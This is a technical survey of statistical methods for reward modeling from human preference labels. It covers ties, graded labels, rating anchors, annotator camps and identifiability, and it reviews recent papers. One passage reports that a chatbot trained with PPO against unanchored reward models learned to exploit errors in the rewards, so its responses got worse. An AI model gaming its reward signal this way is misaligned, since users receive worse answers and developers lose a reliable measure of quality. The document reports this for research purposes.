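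Afsharrad and colleagues also show why one graded label per pair isn't enough. They prove that if the model puts every training pair in the interval that matches its label, multiplying all the rewards and cut-offs by any number above 1 lowers the loss. Training would push them towards infinity, so the researchers penalize large cut-offs. In effect, a flexible network can fit one label per pair without any noise. When several annotators give the same pair different labels, no single reward gap can match them all, so the data contain some information about the spread.

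They trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose labels have seven levels. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, their model predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. Adding cut-offs afterwards to models trained by other methods gave at most 16% and 49%. Cut-offs that were symmetric around zero usually worked better than separate ones for each side. These results suggest that grades carry information about the strength of preferences, but they don't test whether the model can separate strong disagreement from weak preference.

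### Grades as estimates of a win rate

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, interpret grades without thresholds. They assign each label a number between 0 and 1, representing the share of the population that prefers the first response. They suggest telling annotators, for example, that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the first response. They assume only that, for any pair, the average label equals the true win rate.

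Under this assumption, they proved that graded and binary labels give the same expected loss, because the loss depends only on the labels' average. Ten labels of 0.6 have the same effect as six labels of 1 and four of 0. Even with unlimited data, this method therefore identifies only the win rate, although the separate labels might distinguish a mild pair from a contested one. If annotators follow the suggested instructions, even the separate labels may not help, because well-informed annotators would report 60% in both cases.

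The method gains efficiency, because a grade is a less noisy estimate of the win rate than a single vote. In an experiment, a small Llama model trained on binary labels was right on 76.7% of pairs from a different dataset, and the same model trained on five-level labels was right on 81.0%. The labels were simulated using another reward model and satisfied the assumption by design.

The threshold in a tie model is useful for separating margins from dispersions. Liu, Pan and colleagues leave it out, arguing that it makes models needlessly complicated because a reward model doesn't have to predict ties. Their argument is reasonable if the developer wants only win rates.

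### Is the threshold really shared?

Some people call ties readily and others almost never do. Cattelan cites Böckenholt and Dillon, who noted that some people use only part of a response scale, and a later model by Böckenholt that gives each person their own thresholds.

Differences in annotators' thresholds cause little error if the same mix of annotators judges every pair. Suppose half the annotators have a threshold of 0.1 and half have one of 0.9. For the pair with a margin of 0.36, a developer who assumed a common threshold of 0.5 would still estimate the margin correctly and would estimate s as 1.47 instead of 1.41. But if only the annotators with the 0.1 threshold judged that pair, the developer would estimate a margin of 1.8 and an s of 7.1, both five times too large. Assigning annotators to pairs at random prevents this.

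Mixing human and AI judges is riskier. In the 13,952 argument comparisons used in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people called 14 to 18% ties, depending on the quality they were judging. Mistral-7B, a small language model, called up to 92% ties when prompted to reason step by step. If the arguments were all evenly matched, its threshold for calling a tie would be roughly eight to ten times as large as people's, relative to the spread of its judgments. Giving the model a few examples reversed the tendency, so the threshold depends on the prompt as well as the judge.

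Thresholds that vary between pairs are a more basic problem. Cattelan mentions Henery's model of chess results, in which the threshold depends on the two players. If every pair can have its own threshold, each pair's share of ties comes with a new unknown, so ties no longer help to separate the margin from s.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) suggests this is a real concern for chatbots. It found that a query's difficulty and subjectivity predicted draws better than the closeness of the two chatbots' ratings did. Part of this finding could be consistent with a shared threshold. Two chatbots with similar overall ratings can give very different answers to a particular query, and a subjective query may change the share of draws by increasing s. But difficulty could easily change what a draw means, for example if users choose a draw when they can't check the two answers to a hard question.

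When annotators call a tie because they can't compare two responses, a contested response can go undetected. Suppose 15% of annotators do this for the pair with a margin of 0.80 and dispersions of 3 and 1. Then 46% of all annotators choose the first response, 25% call a tie and 29% choose the second. From these shares, the formulas give a margin of 0.34 and an s of 1.5, almost the same as for the pair with a margin of 0.36 and dispersions of 1.

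A developer who knew the cut-offs could detect this error from the grades. The z-values at the four cut-offs should rise in equal steps, but here the steps are 0.29, 0.66 and 0.28. The outer steps imply an s of about 3.5 and the middle one an s of 1.5, so there are too many ties for a single bell curve. A simpler precaution is to offer separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare", because a single option to abstain would mix the two.

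### Comparing two preferences

Annotators could avoid thresholds by comparing one preference with another. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose showing an annotator two pairs of responses, each with a recorded winner, and asking which preference is stronger. The pairs can come from different prompts. The chatbot then learns to give the stronger preference a larger reward gap than the weaker one.

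Such labels can compare units between prompts, which ordinary comparisons can't do. In the earlier example, the poem's margins and dispersions were four times the summary's, but the win rates were the same. Suppose annotators judge whether their preference between two neighbouring poems is stronger than their preference between two neighbouring summaries, regardless of which poem or summary they prefer. If the two preferences vary independently, annotators will call the poem preference stronger 84% of the time, compared with 50% if the units were equal.

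However, this measures the typical strength of an individual's preference, not the average margin. Annotators on both sides of a contested pair have strong preferences. People would call a contested pair with a margin of zero and an s of 3.2 the stronger preference 72% of the time when comparing it with a pair that had a margin of 0.36 and an s of 1.4. A developer who gave the contested pair the larger reward gap would again confuse disagreement with reward magnitude, this time by making the gap too large. It is also unclear how annotators should answer when they disagree with a recorded winner.

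If annotators instead take direction into account, so that a strong preference for the recorded loser counts as a large negative difference, the answer depends on the margins. They will then favour the poem pair only 55% of the time. In principle, that figure and the two ordinary win rates determine the ratio between the units, but reliably distinguishing 55% from 50% would take about a thousand judgments.

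Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea without human annotators. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 compared the strength of preferences from a dataset that also had AI-generated scores. It called 7.9% of the comparisons ties, which the researchers discarded, and it agreed with the order of the score differences in 75% of the rest. According to a separate reward model, a chatbot trained on GPT-4.1's labels beat one trained by ordinary DPO 62% of the time, and a chatbot trained directly on the score differences beat it 57% of the time. The labels seem useful for training, but whether people can compare the strength of preferences consistently across prompts remains untested.

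### Judging a response on its own

Psychologists have long looked for a "rational origin", the natural zero that comparisons lack. Cattelan cites a 1957 paper by Thurstone and Jones and a 2004 paper by Böckenholt on the problem, and concludes that finding an origin requires further choice experiments or further assumptions.

A further experiment could offer people bundles. If the value of two gifts together is the sum of their separate values, people will prefer a pen and a mug to the pen alone only if they like the mug. An item that makes no difference when added has a value of zero. Bundles work less well for chatbot responses, because a second answer to the same question is rarely worth as much as the first.

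A direct judgment is easier to collect. Annotators can say whether a response is good enough, which compares its utility with a fixed standard instead of another response. One standard gives only the ratio of the mean to the dispersion, but Fang and colleagues proved that two standards identify both. Let τ₁ be the lower threshold and τ₂ the higher one, and let z₁ and z₂ be the z-values of the shares of judgments that put the response above each. Then

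dispersion = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂)

mean = τ₁ + dispersion × z₁

The earlier responses X and Y show how this works with thresholds at −1 for "acceptable" and 1 for "excellent". X has a mean of 0.8 and a dispersion of 3, so 73% of people find it acceptable and 47% find it excellent. Y has a mean of 0.36 and a dispersion of 1, so 91% find it acceptable but only 26% find it excellent. X's percentages correspond to z-values of 0.60 and −0.07, from which we can recover its dispersion, 2/0.67 ≈ 3, and its mean, −1 + 3 × 0.60 = 0.8.

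The calculation doesn't require opponents or any assumption about correlation. If a hundred people sorted each response into the three categories, the 95% interval for its dispersion would be about 2.1 to 4.3 for X and about 0.8 to 1.2 for Y. These estimates are at least as precise as those from the 200 well-chosen comparisons with known references described earlier.

Placing the thresholds at −1 and 1 sets the origin and unit for the whole dataset only if the standards mean the same thing for every prompt. If people judge poems by one standard of excellence and summaries by another, each prompt may again have its own origin and unit.

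The standards also have to be the same for every person. If both of a person's thresholds shift up or down together, and the shift varies between people, its variance adds to the variance of every response. With a variance of 3 between people's standards, Y would appear to have a dispersion of 2. Each person's shift is the same for all responses, so it makes their apparent utilities positively correlated and cancels out when that person compares two responses. The shifts make a strict annotator and a lenient one seem to disagree about everything, even if they would always choose the same response.

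### Anchors from a reward model or an AI judge

Fang and colleagues call the two threshold labels anchors. They trained a Gaussian reward model on human vote shares and anchors, giving the anchor loss a tenth of the weight of the preference loss. They proved that the estimated means and dispersions approach the true values as both datasets grow, provided the functions are smooth enough and each anchor reflects a random draw from the response's utility distribution. In a simulation that met this condition, the anchored model recovered both the means and the dispersions, and it still did better than the ordinary Gaussian model with up to 40% of the anchors corrupted.

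For real responses, they had no suitable human labels, so they generated the anchors automatically. One set came from Skywork, an existing reward model. For the others, two DeepSeek models scored each response on six qualities, such as factual correctness and clarity, and the researchers took a weighted average of those scores. They put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each set of scores. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, for two training datasets and two sizes of Llama model.

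| Reward model | MultiPref, 3 billion parameters | MultiPref, 8 billion | HelpSteer2, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 72.6% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian | 73.2% | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Anchored, Skywork | 82.1% | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| Anchored, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 80.7% | 88.8% |
| Anchored, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.1% | 87.6% |

Anchors helped a lot on MultiPref but barely helped the larger model on HelpSteer2. The gain was also much smaller on PPE-P, a benchmark of human votes. Among the smaller models trained on MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model scored higher on PPE-P (59.3%) than the model anchored by DeepSeek-V4-Flash (58.2%) and another anchored model (56.3%). At 8 billion parameters, the Skywork-anchored model scored slightly higher than the Bradley–Terry model (61.3% vs. 60.4%).

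These gains don't show that the model has learned the right dispersions. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so a model that learns from its labels could improve by imitating it. Imitation may not fully explain the gains, because on HelpSteer3 the smaller model anchored by DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83.8%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone scored 81.7%. A useful control would be a model with equal dispersions and the same anchors, but the researchers compared the anchored models only with models that had no anchors.

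The anchors contain no human disagreement. Each source gives a response a single score, which always falls into the same category. The observed share above each threshold is therefore 0% or 100%, and fitting the anchors perfectly would require a dispersion close to zero. The network outputs larger dispersions partly because it can't predict the scores perfectly from the text.

The human votes can also increase the fitted dispersions. If Skywork's scores put two responses far apart and people split 60 to 40, the network can fit both the scores and the votes by keeping the large margin and increasing the dispersions. That would be correct if people disagreed strongly about the responses. But the network would do the same if everyone found the responses nearly equal and Skywork's score for one of them was too high.

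Fang and colleagues found that the means and dispersions were strongly correlated in the ordinary Gaussian model and less so in the anchored ones. They take this as a sign that anchors separate quality from uncertainty. But an anchored model's dispersions could be less correlated with its means and still have little to do with human disagreement. A more direct test would be to compare the fitted dispersions with how much people disagreed about new responses.

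They also trained a small chatbot with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and had a separate reward model judge its responses. The responses improved steadily when the chatbot was trained against the anchored models. Training against the ordinary Gaussian model, or against a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes, soon made them worse because the chatbot learned to exploit errors in the rewards. Anchors seem to make a reward model harder to exploit, but the extra supervision from a stronger model could do this even if the dispersions were meaningless.

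### Ratings from several people

Human ratings could supply the anchors that Fang and colleagues lacked. A five-point scale has four thresholds, so the shares of annotators who give a response each rating provide four independent numbers for estimating two unknowns, the response's mean and dispersion. The developer can fix two thresholds to set the origin and unit, then estimate the other two from the ratings of many responses.

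Estimating the dispersion of one response with a standard error of 10% would take about 50 ratings, even if ratings were continuous and normally distributed. HelpSteer2 has three to five ratings per response, which is too few to estimate the dispersion of any single one. But a reward model can pool similar responses to learn which kinds tend to get widely varying ratings.

The model has to keep the information about spread, though. Zhang and colleagues' rating classifier, which predicts the share of each rating, was their best model on HelpSteer2 for finding pairs with significant preferences on both sides. A model they trained to predict only the average rating did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.48 or 0.49. The test set had only about 75 such pairs out of 500, so the classifier's advantage over the best Gaussian model is only suggestive.

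Averages and standard deviations of the raw ratings can mislead because the scale has ends. If the top rating starts at a utility of 1.5, a response with a mean of 3 and a dispersion of 1 will get a 5 from 93% of people. Its ratings will look almost unanimous, even though a response in the middle of the scale can have the same dispersion and get much more varied ratings. A model with thresholds corrects for this, but when nearly everyone gives the top rating, the ratings contain little information about the dispersion.

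Differences in how annotators use the rating scale are harder to correct for. Suppose three annotators rate two responses 5 and 4, 4 and 3, and 3 and 2. All three rate the first response one point higher, but each response gets three different ratings, which looks like disagreement. Chittepu and colleagues cite research showing that annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores.

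A labeling habit that all annotators share does little harm. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted graded labels by one level, their reward model's accuracy barely changed, even when they altered every label, because the learned cut-offs adjusted to the shift. Cut-offs shared by all annotators can't adjust to habits that differ from one annotator to the next.

Developers can reduce the problem by linking each person's ratings. If the same person rates both responses, subtracting one rating from the other removes that person's general leniency. Zhang and colleagues did this with HelpSteer2, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. The differences then work like graded comparisons, so they also can't show which of the two responses people disagree about.

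To correct for leniency and still keep a dispersion for each response, a developer can subtract from each annotator's ratings their average over many randomly assigned responses. This also removes any real tendency to like chatbot responses more than other people do. Some annotators may use the whole scale while others stay between 2 and 4. Dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation makes the spreads equal, but if some annotators have stronger feelings than others, it also removes part of the reward magnitude the developer wants to measure.

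## What if annotators fall into camps instead of a bell curve?

The estimates of dispersion from win rates, ties and grades are based on the assumption that latent utilities follow a bell curve. For one observer, Thurstone made normality part of how he defined the scale, since he could stretch it until the values placed on a specimen followed a bell curve. For a group judging handwriting or essays, he had to assume normality, and he thought this safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of what they were judging.

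Annotators of chatbot responses may well fall into camps. For example, some want a chatbot to refuse a borderline request, while others find the refusal preachy. A bell curve puts most annotators near the average opinion, but in a group split this way, hardly anyone may hold that opinion.

### The same mean and dispersion, with two camps

The earlier response X had a mean of 0.8, a dispersion of 3 and a bell curve. Now suppose that half the annotators value X at 3.63 on average and the other half at −2.03, with a dispersion of 1 within each camp. The mean is still 0.8. The variance is 1 + 2.83² = 9, so the dispersion is still 3. The references are the same as before, with bell curves and dispersions of 1, and the two camps agree about them. X's win rate against a reference with mean m is then

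½ × Φ((3.63 − m)/√2) + ½ × Φ((−2.03 − m)/√2)

| Reference's mean | X wins, bell curve | X wins, two camps |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| −4 | 93.5% | 95.9% |
| −2 | 81.2% | 74.6% |
| 0 | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 43.9% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 19.8% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 2.3% |

X's win rate differs most between the two versions, by almost 10 percentage points, against references about two units above or below X's mean. It differs much less against very weak and very strong references, and in both versions a reference with the same mean as X would win half the time.

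Less distinct camps are very hard to detect. If the camps' averages were 3.3 apart and each camp had a dispersion of 2.5, X would again have a mean of 0.8 and a total dispersion of 3. But its win rates would stay within about half a percentage point of the bell curve's. Detecting that difference would take more than 30,000 judgments, even against the reference where it is largest.

### How far the estimates depend on the shape

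A developer who assumed a bell curve for the two-camp X would get these estimates from unlimited labels against two references:

| References' means | Estimated dispersion | Estimated mean |
|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| −4 and 4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| −6 and 6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The true values are 3 and 0.8. References that lie between the camps make X look more divisive than it is, because one camp nearly always picks X and the other usually rejects it, so the win rate changes slowly. Distant references make X look less divisive than it is. All three estimates are well above Y's dispersion of 1, so the developer would still be right that X is more divisive than Y.

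Replacing the bell curve with another single-peaked curve matters less. With the original X, win rates of 81% and 35% imply that the difference has a standard deviation of 3.2 if it follows a normal curve and 3.5 if it follows a logistic one.

A third reference makes it possible to detect that a bell curve is the wrong shape. For the two-camp X, the z-values against the references at −2, 0 and 2 are 0.66, 0.09 and −0.15, so they fall by 0.57 and then by 0.24. With a bell curve, they would fall by 0.63 each time. With about 360 judgments against each reference, the difference between the two drops would be two standard errors from zero.

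When the references span the whole scale, the win rates show the two camps. Going down the table, the two-camp win rate drops by 4, 21, 21, 10, 24 and 17 points. Each drop is the share of judgments that fall between two consecutive references, so the 10-point drop in the middle reflects the gap between the camps.

This works only if the references are in the right places. Adams and Messick, in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, describe the objection that normality can't be tested because one can always adjust the scale until it holds, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens compared to a rope trick.

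The objection holds for a single response but not for several. Thurstone argued in 1927 that if a scale makes one specimen's distribution normal, it should make the others normal too. A developer could move the references until the z-values for X, the two-camp response, fell evenly. But Y's z-values, which fall by 1.41 per step on the original scale, would then fall unevenly. Thurstone suggested trying triangular and other distribution shapes to see which left the smallest errors.

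### What binary choices reveal about noise

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, worked out how much paired comparisons can reveal about the shape of the noise. He considered models in which, as in Case V, each response has a fixed value plus independent noise with the same distribution for every response, but that distribution need not be a bell curve.

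In such a model, noise affects a win rate only through the difference between two draws. Yellott proved that paired comparisons can't distinguish two noise distributions if the difference between two draws has the same distribution under both, apart from a change of unit.

The Bradley–Terry model requires the difference between two responses' noise terms to follow a logistic distribution, and several kinds of noise satisfy this. The double exponential distribution does, and so does its mirror image. The first has a long upper tail, as if annotators occasionally liked a response far more than usual, while the second has a long lower tail, as if they occasionally disliked one that much. Other, stranger solutions also exist, but Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to use them in a theory of choice.

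The normal distribution is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent quantities is normal, both quantities must be normal too. Thurstone had assumed this in 1927.

In practice, it takes a lot of data even to tell a normal distribution of differences from a logistic one. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, A should beat C 92% of the time under Case V and 91% under Bradley–Terry.

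Choices among three responses reveal more about the noise than pairs do. Suppose A beats B and C 80% of the time each, and B and C are evenly matched. If annotators choose among all three, A should be chosen 67% of the time when the noise has the long upper tail and 71% when it has the long lower one. Yellott proved that pairs and triples together determine the noise distribution, up to its origin and unit, for a large class that includes the normal and the double exponential. He conjectured that this holds in general but later found a counterexample.

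Yellott warns that these theorems generalize only Case V, so they don't cover cases where the dispersion or the camps differ from one response to another. The theorems also require utilities to be independent across responses. Adding 5 to half the annotators' utilities for every response would break that independence, and it would turn a bell curve into two camps without changing anyone's choices.

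### When unequal dispersions look like a different scale

If the noise curve is unknown, a developer may be unable to tell unequal dispersions from a different spacing of the responses. The alternative is a Fechner model, which Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic EU*, defines as

P(first beats second) = G(u₁ − u₂)

Each response has a single scale value, u, and G can be any increasing curve. The Bradley–Terry model and Case V both have this form.

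The mathematical psychologist Geoffrey Iverson studied when Case III models are too, in *Conditions under which Thurstone case III representations for binary choice probabilities* (1979). One example is the earlier set of four specimens whose dispersions rise steadily with quality. Their means are 0, 1, 2.5 and 4.75, and their dispersions are 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375. Now give them evenly spaced scale values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let d be the distance between two specimens on this new scale. The curve

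G(d) = Φ(2 × (1.5^d − 1) / √(1 + 1.5^(2d)))

gives exactly the same win rates of 71%, 85% and 91% for specimens one, two and three steps apart. The match would continue if the series went on forever, so neither more labels nor more specimens of this kind would help.

It works because each specimen's dispersion is half its distance from −2, so moving up one step multiplies every distance and dispersion by 1.5. The same trick works whenever dispersion is proportional to the distance from some fixed point.

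The two accounts give different reward magnitudes. In the first, the gap between the top two specimens is 2.25 times the gap between the bottom two, while in the second the gaps are equal. The second account is odd in that G never rises above 97.7%, so about 2% of votes go to the worse specimen however large the gap is. But careless clicks could have that effect, so a developer could not dismiss the second account for this reason.

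Other response sets can't be rewritten in this way. Ryan cites a theorem by Tversky and Russo that, whatever the noise curve, a single scale can account for a set of win rates only if they satisfy a strict form of strong stochastic transitivity. Both the original X and the two-camp version violate this condition. The two-camp version beats the middle reference 54% of the time, and the middle reference beats the weak one 92% of the time, but the two-camp version beats the weak one only 75% of the time. A developer can therefore rule out every Fechner model for these data without assuming a bell curve.

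In *Thurstonian psychophysics* (1987), Iverson also sought to justify the assumption of normality in Case III. He derived the bell curve from a more general theory of random comparisons and connected it to a property called stability. The difference between two independent normal variables is always normal, whatever their widths, so every pair of responses can share one noise curve, stretched by a different amount. With camps, stretching one curve can't fit every pair, because the difference between the two-camp X and a reference has two peaks, while the difference between Y and a reference has one.

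### Camps that disagree about everything

The two camps in the example agree about the references, which gives the developer a fixed basis for comparison. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show what can happen without that agreement. In their model, each annotator belongs to one of a limited number of hidden types, each with its own rewards. To study identification, they assume that a reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as relevance and style. The weights, β, differ between annotators, and each annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

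Suppose half the annotators have weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. If the first half choose a response with probability p, the other half choose it with probability 1 − p, so every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever β is. The win rates therefore can't show whether the annotators have strong opposing tastes, weak ones or none, even if the responses are compared with new opponents.

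Uneven camps cause the same problem. In this model, a group split equally between weights β and −β has the same effect on win rates as a group that picks at random. If 60% of annotators have weights β and 40% have −β, every win rate is the same as if 20% had weights β and 80% picked at random. In general, win rates depend only on the difference between the share of annotators with each set of weights and the share with the opposite weights.

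The ambiguity should disappear if the developer knows that everyone values some feature, such as accuracy, because then no annotator's weights can be the mirror image of another's. The references are such a feature in the example with X.

Without such a feature, Chidambaram and colleagues recommend asking each annotator to choose the best of three responses. Their recommendation relies on a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which shows that one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of weights if the number of people is unlimited.

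For example, suppose annotators choose among a short, a medium and a long response, and half of them like length as much as the other half dislike it. If each step in length is worth 2 units to one camp and −2 to the other, the medium response gets 12% of first choices. It gets 24% if each step is worth 1 unit and −1, and 33% if nobody cares about length. The pairwise win rates are 50% in all three cases.

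The theorem assumes that the features can vary in every direction, that annotators' weights are unrelated to the responses they see, and that the distribution of weights doesn't have extremely heavy tails. It also assumes that the reward is linear in known features, with logistic choice noise, but real text doesn't come with a list of the features people care about. Neither triples nor a single ranking from each person can show whether the camps last.

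Chidambaram and colleagues note that many varied binary choices from one person can also identify that person's weights. But the number of pairs has to grow with the number of features, so a realistic reward model would need a lot of pairs from each person.

One experiment tested triples on simulated users who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice among phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The method alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. For the two opposed personalities, the best of these models was right 52% and 55% of the time when users chose between two phrases, and 58% for both when they chose among three.

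Models trained with the true types known were right 76% and 77% of the time, so identification in theory didn't lead to accurate estimates here. The researchers also used the evaluation data to pick the best model for each personality, which could raise the accuracy of even useless models slightly above 50%.

### Diffusion reward models

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for camps of annotators in HelpSteer2's ratings, which they put on a scale from 0 to 4, and in MultiPref's graded comparisons.

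| Dataset and quality | Wide disagreement | Separated clusters | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 43% | 28% | 24% |
| HelpSteer2, correctness | 42% | 28% | 24% |
| MultiPref, overall | 46% | 37% | 11% |
| MultiPref, helpfulness | 43% | 34% | 10% |

Wide disagreement means that annotators' ratings differed by at least two points in HelpSteer2, or that annotators preferred opposite responses in MultiPref. Annotators agreed much more about harm, giving fully consistent answers for 87% of the MultiPref pairs.

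Wang and colleagues take the clusters as evidence that preferences have several peaks, but a handful of ratings can form clusters by chance. Suppose three annotators rate a response, and their ratings are drawn from a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.85, then rounded to whole points. The highest and lowest ratings will differ by at least two points 43% of the time, the same rate as in HelpSteer2, and 23% of the time an unused rating will fall between two used ones. Much of the 28% could therefore occur without any camps. In MultiPref, a shortage of ties is enough to leave a gap between slight preferences for one response and slight preferences for the other.

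Their reward model can predict a reward distribution with any number of peaks. A frozen language model encodes the prompt and response, and a small diffusion network uses this encoding to turn random noise into a possible reward. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample from the predicted distribution.

The researchers compared these predictions with people's ratings in HelpSteer2. The predicted helpfulness ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points to match the human ones, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same distribution for every response. For correctness, the figures were 0.85 and 1.02, although the baseline was slightly better on two other measures. The researchers didn't test the model against a separate bell curve for each response, so the improvement could come from predicting the average rating better rather than the shape of the distribution.

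The model predicted several peaks for 63% of the responses with both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 38% of the responses whose ratings were at most one point apart. The number of peaks is therefore related to disagreement, but it is a poor guide to whether annotators fall into camps on any particular response.

Whether the training data identify these shapes depends on the version of the model. The version tested against human ratings was trained on 569,000 examples with explicit scores for qualities such as helpfulness. With enough data, such a model can learn the distribution of scores among responses that the encoder represents similarly. But if the encoder represents a good answer and a subtly wrong one similarly, the model should predict two peaks even if all annotators agree about both answers.

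The other version learned from 273,000 pairs labelled only with a winner and a loser. These labels contain no scores, so Wang and colleagues set the target to 0.5 for every winner and −0.5 for every loser. If 60% of the labels favour a response, 60% of its targets are at 0.5 and 40% are at −0.5. The targets therefore form two peaks whether the response is mildly better or contested.

A second part of the loss adjusts the gap between the rewards, but it also uses only which response won and which lost. It approximates a likelihood for the full reward distributions. Even the exact likelihood would depend on those distributions only through the probability of a win, and distributions with many different shapes can give the same probability. The comparisons therefore don't identify the shapes this version produces.

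### Conclusions that don't need a bell curve

Asking the same person twice still measures persistent disagreement, because the formula that Saravanan and colleagues proved doesn't assume that utilities follow a particular distribution. But the bell curve matters when a developer converts the result into variances. Suppose annotators compare the two-camp X with the middle reference, the camps are permanent, and all other variation is momentary. Annotators asked twice will change their answer 7.5% of the time. The bell-curve formulas would estimate the persistent variance at about 35 times the momentary variance, when the true ratio is 4. The estimated margin would be nearly right, at 0.53 units of momentary noise instead of 0.57.

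Ties give a similar result. With a known threshold of 0.5, annotators would call a tie between the two-camp X and the middle reference 6% of the time, versus 12% for the bell-curve version. The tie formulas would give a standard deviation of 6.9 for the difference, more than twice the true 3.2, and a margin of 0.70 instead of 0.80. The developer would correctly conclude that people disagree strongly about X but would overestimate how much.

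The error is in the opposite direction for a developer who ranks responses by their worst outcomes. The 1% quantile of X's utility is −6.2 with a bell curve and −4.1 with two camps, so a Gaussian reward model would penalize X too heavily in the two-camp case, even if it estimated the mean and dispersion correctly.

Some patterns of win rates rule out bell curves. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Thurstone's model can't produce this cycle, even with unequal dispersions and correlated utilities, because the response with the higher mean wins more than half the time.

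For the same reason, the sign of a margin reliably shows which answer is better on average only if opinions are roughly symmetric around their average. In the earlier college admissions example, the answer that mentions the Pell Grant is better on average, and a bell curve with the same mean and dispersion would predict that it wins 61% of comparisons. It actually wins 20%, and a Gaussian reward model could fit that rate only by giving the better answer the lower mean.
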